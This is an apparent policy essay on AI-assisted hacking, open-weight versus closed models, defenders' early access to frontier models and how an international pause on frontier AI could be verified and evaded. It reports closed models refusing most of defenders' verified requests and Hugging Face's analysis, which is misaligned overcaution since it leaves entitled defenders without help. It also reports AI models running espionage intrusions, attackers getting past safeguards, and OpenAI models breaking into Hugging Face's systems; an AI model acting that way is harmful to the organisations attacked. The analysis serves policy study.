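The clearest claim that attackers favour open-weight models comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that studies Chinese hackers. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that these hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards. It is also cheap and easy to customise. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, add that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines.

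Yet the cases in which investigators have named a model include many closed ones:

| Actor | What the model was for | Model |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state group | Most stages of an espionage campaign | Claude, closed |
| Vapor Panda, linked to China | Planning and carrying out intrusions | DeepSeek, open-weight, and an unidentified commercial model |
| Grimfengxi, Chinese hacking group | Writing attack code | DeepSeek, open-weight |
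| Slime22, a hacking group | Moving through a Taiwanese technology company's systems | Claude Code, closed |
| A company selling hacking software | Helping to decrypt stolen messages | ChatGPT, closed |
| Suspected Chinese state hackers | Attacks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight, with Claude Code |

In the ChatGPT case, thousands of screenshots on an openly accessible shared drive showed a company of about ten people selling hacking software to at least four groups, for the equivalent of roughly $44,500 to $74,000. One small supplier can therefore pass a model's benefits to several groups that may never use the model themselves.

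In the last case in the table, the attackers used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands, according to Deepwatch, another security company. Attackers who can combine products this way may use a closed model for the steps it will help with and an open-weight model for the rest.

The evidence about which models attackers prefer also comes mostly from Chinese groups. They may choose DeepSeek partly because it works well in Chinese and because Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell access in China. Li says hackers there still want Western models but find their safeguards hard to get past. Closed-model safeguards therefore seem to deter some attackers, as Saxe expects, but do not keep out the most determined.

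When TeamT5 spoke to reporters in August, it had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model than DeepSeek's. Its researchers thought Kimi K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. If the researchers are right, these groups are using weaker models than the ones they could already download. During a pause, they could keep improving by switching to stronger existing models as those became cheaper to run.

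### New attacks or faster ones?

Most of the evidence shows gains in speed and scale. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may be failed attempts, so the increase in successful attacks is probably much smaller than the nearly fortyfold increase in commands.

CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda's techniques familiar, but the group had not used AI tools in the attacks CrowdStrike had seen before, and it now attacked a wider range of industries. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the software probably helped the group gain more access in less time and did not reflect a new mission. In Kaspersky's case, human attackers first broke in by hand, looked around for about a day, and were then inactive for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control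 of the network's main administrator accounts.

The agents in the Taiwanese case were limited in what they could find. They downloaded sample code for the government's login system and identified several possible flaws, but none led to a confirmed break-in. The Insider reports that the actual break-ins used ordinary weaknesses, including parts of a government website that required no password. An outside expert quoted by TechRadar said the agents had invented nothing new.

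Google's Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign support this, since a person kept giving instructions throughout. Nambiar also called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, but that description fits badly with CrowdStrike's account of a group that has spied on governments since 2021.

AI can still do a lot of harm by speeding up familiar attacks. TeamT5 says state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because the groups could have gained staff or new orders at the same time. But a team that saves hours on each target can attack targets that weren't worth the effort before, such as small suppliers and local governments.

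For defenders, it matters whether attackers have new methods or only more time. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's advice to organisations, which includes changing exposed keys, updating internet-facing equipment and monitoring servers. Organisations could do all of this during a pause. If stronger models let attackers routinely find flaws that nobody knew about, this advice would protect organisations less. These cases suggest that a pause would do little about the attacks now under way, but they are not evidence against its value in preventing new kinds of attack later.

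### Why reported cases cannot give the share of open models

Counting published cases does not reliably show what share of AI-assisted attacks use open-weight models, because investigators detect the use of open-weight and closed models at different rates. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with each kind. If developers detect 40 of the closed-model attacks and investigators identify the model in 5 of the open-weight ones, the published record will contain 45 cases. Open-weight models will account for only 11 per cent of those cases, although attackers used them in half of the attacks.

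The bias could also run the other way, making open-weight models look more common than they are, if developers kept most cases to themselves while security companies published every exposed server they found. Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. CrowdStrike recorded about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, but some of the increase may reflect better detection.

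Even what counts as one case is uncertain. Vapor Panda's campaign could be counted as one case, nine or more than 200, and two companies may describe the same group under different names. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labels for separate actors or sets of activity under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Nobody could compile an equivalent list for downloaded models, because no company receives the requests users send to them.

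Investigators could better estimate the share of AI-assisted break-ins that use open-weight models if they examined a random sample of break-ins and recorded the same facts about each one: whether the attackers used AI, which model, where it ran, and how the investigators knew. They would also have to publish how often they could not establish these facts. If 200 AI-assisted break-ins included 40 with open-weight models, 60 with closed ones and 100 with an unknown model, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

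Insurance claims would help researchers draw such a sample, because insurers know how many organisations they cover and often pay for an investigation after a loss. The results would be most useful for studying crimes such as extortion. They would miss many attacks on uninsured organisations and most espionage, since a ministry may never make a claim after a foreign state secretly reads its email.

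Insurers and developers could also compare records to estimate the total number of attacks. If a sample of claims included 50 attacks that used one closed model, and its developer had already detected 20 of them, that would suggest the developer detects about 40 per cent of such attacks. If the developer had 200 cases on record, the estimated total would then be about 500. The true number would be higher if conspicuous attacks were more likely to appear in both sets of records.

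Police could find evidence on seized servers that neither insurers nor developers can see. A criminal's server may hold a downloaded model, records of its use, or bills for a closed service. Police could report these findings in a standard form without naming victims. But they can examine only the servers they can reach, which will usually belong to criminals in countries that cooperate and seldom to foreign intelligence services.

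## Whether defenders can keep their head start with existing models

Several of the attacks of 2026 succeeded through weaknesses that organisations could have fixed with the tools they already had. This casts doubt on the assumption, made by opponents of a frontier pause, that defenders stay ahead only if they have better models than attackers do. Mythos Preview provides a more direct test of that assumption, because Anthropic gave it to a limited group of defenders at least four months before criminals could download any model close to it in capability.

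### What a head start is worth

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals use, and the makers fix 600 of them before criminals get an equally good model. A hospital that has installed half of those fixes by then is still exposed to 700 flaws, 300 of which it could eliminate by installing the remaining fixes.

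A fix can help attackers at first, because publishing it reveals that the flaw exists. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote login, that attackers were already using in early November. The US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. Researchers had catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, but only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks a head start prevents. But that share could rise. Just Security puts the historical share of flaws that attackers exploit at 5 to 6 per cent, and notes that building an attack used to take experts a lot of time, whereas Mythos Preview might do it within hours.

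Attackers also have to find the same flaws as defenders, and there are signs that they often would. OpenSSH's developers say they have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. By September, VulnCheck, a security company, had identified 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them, so a company that delays reporting a flaw can't assume that no one else knows about it.

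### Who received early access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are a tiny fraction of that number, but they can protect many people because most of them make or run systems that millions depend on.

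OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open to more people from the start. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams whose identity and work it had verified. It later made the scheme part of a larger programme called Daybreak, which has two levels of access.

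How many of a defender's requests OpenAI's models will carry out depends heavily on the defender's level of access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of requests that defenders make. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them, the version for the lower level with 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the higher level offers, with 95 per cent. The set presumably contained mostly risky requests, since OpenAI recommends the lower level to most defenders, but an organisation can still pass OpenAI's checks and find that the model refuses some of its work.

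Organisations outside both schemes can benefit indirectly. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco use OpenAI's models to protect their customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In September OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. Hospitals and town councils are the defenders most likely to need this help, but the promise came five months after the first large companies began using Mythos Preview.

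### What maintainers had fixed by November

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within seven weeks, but it gives no total for how many they had fixed. The public record is better for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software.

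By 2 November the models had reported 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent of those genuine. Anthropic had passed 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12 per cent.

That percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they were. They had received many of the reports only since September, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, so some were probably false alarms. But even if every fix was for a report that outside firms had checked, maintainers would still have fixed only a third of those 1,862.

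In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, with only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and just 15 new ones since September. Neither count measures how many users had installed the fixes.

The table sets these repairs beside the progress of open-weight models.

| 2026 | Defenders | Open-weight models |
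|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Best model is about five months behind in general ability |
| May | Maintainers have fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported | No open-weight model is close to Mythos Preview |
| June | About 150 more organisations get access | GLM-5.2 matches closed models four months older on narrow hacking tasks |
| August and September | Maintainers have fixed 421 flaws of all kinds | GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at building attacks from known flaws |
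| November | Maintainers have fixed 629 | None has been shown to match Mythos Preview across a whole operation |

Epoch AI's trend suggests that open-weight models will fully match Mythos Preview around May 2027. If so, defenders had used just over half of their head start by November. They may have less time left than the trend implies. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments put China at this level already or slightly less than a year away.

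### Why existing models could be enough for years

Maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month between April and November. At that pace they would need about four years to work through the reports they already have, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the other possible flaws. The pace may well rise, and many of the reports will turn out to be wrong. Even so, if frontier training had stopped in April, the models available then would have found enough flaws to keep these maintainers busy well past the end of the year. A model that was better at finding flaws would mainly have added to their backlog.

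Organisations that fix their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Microsoft had issued over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, more than four times its total for all of 2025. Both cases suggest that available models can help fix many flaws where people have the time and authority to make repairs.

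Defenders might have made some of their gains without Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that it finds flaws better than other models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also complains that Anthropic releases too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims. If he is right about the model, defenders lost little by being outside Glasswing and would lose little if the next model never came.

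The best reply is that newer models might speed up repairs as well as the search for flaws. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. A more accurate model would also waste less of maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of the 34 were not security flaws, and six were minor ones.

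But expert checking can also prevent false alarms, and it is available now. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two European Union cyber bodies reviewed 27 software projects using existing models and human experts. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and a small review by specialists is easier to keep accurate than a scan of hundreds of projects. Still, the result suggests that paying for more experts would relieve maintainers sooner than waiting for a better model.

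### Flaws that older models miss

The clearest evidence that a stronger model finds more flaws comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most of the browser's code probably did not change between the two versions, so Opus 4.6 presumably missed many of the 271.

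The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In a controlled test, researchers could run both models on the same version of a program, with the same budget, and count the real flaws that only the newer model found. They could then give the older model several times the budget. If it found most of those flaws, defenders could make up for the lack of a newer model by spending more on the one they have.

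Suppose the newer model can find flaws that the older one can't, however much is spent running it. During a pause, those flaws would stay in the software, unknown to both attackers and defenders, unless a follower trained a model of equal strength. Under the break-even condition in the worked comparison, exposure would rise only if defenders lost more than attackers did.

CSIS says attackers keep changing how they use AI, so defenders have to update their systems continuously. It lists attacks that mislead defenders' own AI tools or corrupt the data those tools learn from. A pause could make such attacks easier, because an attacker could spend years studying a defensive model that did not change.

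However, most of the updating CSIS has in mind does not require a more capable model. Defenders can watch for new kinds of attack, correct their tools and install fixes while using the same model. They could also retrain a defensive model against new tricks if the pause allowed post-training. CSIS adds that the strongest results for AI in defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, so ordinary organisations have yet to benefit from much of what existing models can do.

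### Hugging Face's defence with an open-weight model

Hugging Face had to use existing models against stronger ones when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype broke into its systems in an attack that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. After closed models refused much of the analysis, the company relied on the open-weight GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released about a month before.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to determine what the intruders had done, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that the model also detected the attack, but Hugging Face names GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis and does not identify the model behind its alarm system.

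So a model well behind the attackers' was good enough to investigate a break-in, but nothing Hugging Face had in place prevented it. OpenAI (2026) says its models got in partly through previously unknown flaws, which is what opponents of a pause fear from stronger models. The intruders were also unusually restrained. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes an employee who found that every destructive command the intruders sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. Criminals set on causing damage might have left less time for analysis.

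Some have cited the case as an argument against restrictions. Willison calls it the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. David Sacks concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face itself says it is not arguing against safeguards. It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

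Hugging Face would have suffered most if both closed and open-weight models had been restricted. If a ban on new open-weight releases had begun in early June, its staff would have had to use an older open-weight model, and the closed models would still have refused their requests. A pause on frontier training alone would have left GLM-5.2 available. OpenAI let the company into its trusted-access scheme only after the attack, so a government that wanted to restrict both kinds of model would need to get defenders vetted in advance, including small organisations that don't expect an attack.

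### Why months are worth less in biology

A head start of a few months helps defenders because repairs can be quick. Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to fix on average. In six months, one team could complete 13 such repairs in a row, and each would protect users as soon as they installed it.

Biological defences take far longer to build, and Amodei expects an adequate response to take several years even in the best case. If a vaccine took three years to develop and distribute, a six-month head start would cover only a sixth of that time, and the unfinished vaccine would protect nobody. Governments could still use the months to stockpile protective equipment or improve outbreak detection, which would help against many diseases.

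Just Security argues that Glasswing's approach is unusually well suited to defending against hacking, because a model that finds a software flaw can help repair it almost as readily as exploit it. Knowing how a pathogen could cause harm helps much less in developing a treatment. Sharing a dangerous biological model with trusted laboratories would therefore help defenders much less than sharing Mythos Preview did, unless attackers had to wait years for an equivalent.

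## Extending a pause to open-weight releases and post-training

To slow attackers as well as the leading companies, an agreement would have to cover new open-weight releases, post-training and research on cheaper training. It could restrict all three, though the restrictions would have some downsides. Controlling the model copies that people have already downloaded would be much harder.

Early proposals focused mainly on limiting the size of training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) suggested banning the development of AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, with an international agency to enforce the ban.

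### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction. It sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers treat misuse by attackers as a secondary reason for a halt, so the draft leaves some gaps on how offensive capability spreads.

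Article IV sets limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that training requires:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may post-train an existing model with more than 10²³ operations.
- Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² operations must report it, submit the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list.

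Smaller training runs need no permission. The training limit is below the amount of computation used to train some models that were already public in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better methods would let developers do more with the same computation.

Most of the other articles help enforce these limits. Article V gives owners 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and may continue running existing models. Under Article VI, inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards, and the United States and China may jointly cap yearly production. Article VII allows inspectors, cameras and power meters inside the facilities. If inspectors can't verify what a chip is doing, its owner must switch it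 off.

Article X offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. It also allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. The United States and China must both approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Article XII permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities working towards superintelligence.

### New releases and old copies

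None of the fifteen articles forbids publishing a model's weights. Most new releases would be harmless in practice, because a model trained within the training limit would usually be weaker than the open-weight models attackers already have. But a company could publish the weights of a closed frontier model it had already finished without breaking the limit, and attackers would gain several months of progress in a day.

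An extra clause could ban the release of any model above the training limit whose weights were not public when the agreement took effect. Inspectors would notice a breach quickly but could not undo it. The clause would therefore depend on penalties severe enough to deter release and security good enough to prevent theft.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, does suggest rules on releasing weights, though for models that could automate AI research. The closest precedent he finds is the 2013 addition of "intrusion software" to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control regime. He also suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. That would probably make the model worse at hacking, but also at repairing software.

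Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and try only to prevent large modifications to them. They count between 50 and 100 models above the training limit by mid-2025, many of them with published weights.

The researchers would let existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement did not cover hacking, and open-weight models have since become much better at it. The researchers argue that once a model is dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

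### Why small fine-tuning runs escape the limits

The post-training limit does not cover better agent software and prompts, because they leave a model's weights unchanged. The coalition's technical body would watch for new prompting methods that made old models more capable, but it could not withdraw a method that had already spread.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A frontier run on 100,000 chips for five months would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations if each chip matched an H100, and more if the chips were newer. The table compares these runs with the proposed limits, using the draft's estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

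| Run or limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 6 × 10¹⁹ | About 1 hour |
| Reporting threshold | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Post-training limit | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Training limit | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 years |
| Frontier run | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2,600 years |

The fine-tuning run needs about one twenty-millionth as much computation as the frontier run. To make it reportable, governments would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 160. Inspectors would then have to review a great many harmless runs by universities and small companies.

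The limits would work better against large post-training projects. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, which had itself taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The two models' rounded totals differ by about 10²⁴, ten times the post-training limit, although rounding could account for much of that. A developer that wanted to improve an open-weight model this much would probably have to use declared chips or cheat.

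Cheating would be easier on post-training than on pre-training. Scher and colleagues consider it somewhat impractical to break the training limit on 16 unmonitored H100s, because that would take two years, but the same chips would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. The draft also applies its limits to each run and does not add up successive runs on one model, so ten runs just under the reporting threshold would come close to the post-training limit without being reported. A cumulative limit for each model would close this loophole in the text, but inspectors still could not check compliance on clusters they do not monitor.

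### Restricting research on cheaper training

Today's frontier run would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after about six and a half years if training became three times more efficient each year, or after about two and a half years if it became sixteen times more efficient each year.

Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Members may not publish, fund or teach prohibited research. The ban on publishing matters most for ordinary attackers, who could not use a method that a laboratory kept secret until it leaked.

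This research is hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which ones were useful.

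A ban could discourage most researchers even if inspectors missed some of the work. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. If efficiency gains slowed to a tenth of the threefold rate, the six and a half years would become about 65. That estimate is less reassuring if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, not scarce human experts.

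### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors could monitor activity most easily inside declared data centres. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to running models. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly.

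Scher's catalogue has 28 measures. He considers automated code review especially useful at declared organisations, because software could report only suspected breaches and keep trade secrets from human inspectors. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability, which would be easier with open-weight models than with secret ones because inspectors could download them. A suspicious result would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it.

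Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become unworkable as the limits fall. Inspectors can shut down a declared facility, and only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, but a small cluster can fit in an ordinary building.

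Satellites reliably detect data centres of more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. The next table shows how easily governments could find clusters, according to the draft, and how long each cluster would take to exceed the limits.

| Hidden H100s | How easily governments could find them | Time to post-training limit | Time to training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | With difficulty | 12 days | 4 months |
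| 1,000 | Unclear | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Relatively easily | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Even the largest of these clusters would take more than four years to complete the frontier run in the earlier table. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of catching an attempt to pass the frontier, but a much poorer chance of catching someone improving an existing open-weight model.

Nobody knows how many chips are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, located those housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If 200,000 of those were in clusters of 100, governments would have to find 2,000 sites, far more than they could search with 20 challenge inspections a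 year in each country. They would need sales records and whistleblowers to narrow the search.

### How the hardwired pause would treat open weights

The hardwired pause relies more on the chips themselves. New chips would run only approved models, and countries would retire the old stock.

This could eventually restrict the use of downloaded copies, which the 2025 draft does not attempt. A model's files can last indefinitely, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip works for only a few years. As old chips failed, an attacker would need new ones, which would not run a model missing from the approved list.

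The effect on open weights would depend on that list. If it included GLM-5.3, defenders could use the model to investigate break-ins, but attackers could use it too. If the list left the model out, both groups would lose it. Approving only the exact published version would exclude copies that attackers had modified to refuse less, but also a security company's own fine-tuned version, unless regulators approved that separately.

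It is uncertain whether chips could enforce such a list. The closest precedent Scher finds is digital rights management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and music and has a poor record. Chips would also have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult while manufacturers keep parts of their hardware and software secret. Attackers would notice little until older chips had gone out of use. If the rules did not cover consumer graphics chips, attackers could keep running smaller models on them even after that.

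### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

A secret restart would get faster as computing power grew, so deterring one would take more and more monitoring. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two countries would still find that monitoring worthwhile.

In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts too, and both get 1.0. Let *p* be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

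2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*,

which means that *p* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The chance of being caught depends on how intensively countries monitor each other and how long they have to respond. If monitoring would detect cheating an average of *m* times a month, the chance of at least one detection in the *w* months available is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 per cent, *mw* must be at least 0.383, so halving the time available doubles the detection rate required.

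Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The follower's secret catch-up time must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. It falls to that level after 18.9 months of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains by pausing.

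| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Countries need two months to restart after detecting a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts, but the table suggests that cheaper inspections would extend an agreement considerably. Slower growth in computing power would also help, which is an argument for the production cap in Article VI or the hardwired pause. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking.

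A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable in this example, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. That is poor protection against an irreversible act such as publishing a stronger model. Gan's calculation also covers only governments. Criminals who fine-tune a downloaded model would lose nothing if the agreement ended, so the threat of a restart would not deter them.

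### Ending the pause

An agreement also needs a way to end, and earlier treaties offer little guidance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is simple to verify, but if developers expected the limits to lapse, they could spend the final months preparing to speed up.

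The conditions could include better protection against AI-assisted attacks. Finke notes that accurate conditions are often hard to verify. For example, governments could measure how quickly hospitals install fixes, but a hospital might install every fix and still fall to a new kind of attack. Simulated attacks on a random sample of hospitals would be a better test, though countries might resist letting foreign inspectors run them or see the results.

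Countries may also want to leave early. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and would make the departing country give up or disable its large clusters. Their version would give defenders more warning before stronger models appeared, but a country that feared being overtaken might be less willing to sign it.

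### Objections and what remains out of reach

Scher and colleagues argue that such an agreement would not put ordinary computer users under surveillance, because few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They admit that if training kept getting cheaper, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they want to restrict research instead.

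But enforcing limits on research requires monitoring researchers. Scher warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that governments could misuse some of his proposed measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. The draft responds to fears of authoritarianism by arguing that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in as few as one to ten people. This argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is a serious prospect. A government worried mainly about hacking would find it harder to justify interviewing scientists and tracking their jobs, especially when many attacks exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix.

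Extending the pause would also stop some useful research. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, and they allow exemptions for work such as medical technology and safety evaluations. They do not mention software defence, although the head of the technical body could exempt other activities considered safe. Even without an exemption, defenders could fine-tune existing models without permission if they stayed below the reporting threshold. A larger exemption might let them build a better tool for finding flaws, but its weights would need strong protection because the tool would also help attackers.

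Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. The researchers rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and the reluctance of most scientists to break the law. These would probably work better against a large secret project than against a few people with a downloaded model, who do not need many colleagues or a data centre. Even if every government complied, such a group could keep using the weights and methods that were public when the agreement began, on too few chips to attract an inspection. Its capabilities would depend heavily on how much developers had published by then, so each strong open-weight release before an agreement would permanently reduce what the agreement could achieve.

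## Limits on release outside a pause agreement

A developer can publish less without waiting for an international agreement. Between October and December 2026, four large Chinese developers announced changes to how they train or release their models, and the Chinese government proposed export controls on offensive AI. Such measures could slow the spread of hacking ability whether or not the leading companies pause.

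### Removing hacking material from training

In October, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed security material from the data for two stages of training and kept the general programming data. The two stages were mid-training, which comes between pre-training and post-training, and reinforcement learning, where some tasks involved looking for flaws.

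Moonshot also tested a similar version without these changes. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the filtered one scored 81.0 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

The filtered version therefore fails twice as often, on 19 per cent of the test instead of 9.5. An attacker who needs only one common flaw would hardly notice, but the difference could matter in a long operation. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each succeeds at the same rate as on the test. The unfiltered version would complete 37 per cent of attacks and the filtered one 12 per cent. If both could retry each failed step once, the figures would rise to 91 and 69 per cent. Easy retries would thus offset much of the effect of filtering, unless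 the filtered version kept failing at the same steps.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so the standard allows Moonshot to release an open-weight model much better than any that attackers can already download. Filtering made Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 smaller, but the new model still scored higher on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who had been using Kimi K3 could still gain capability by switching.

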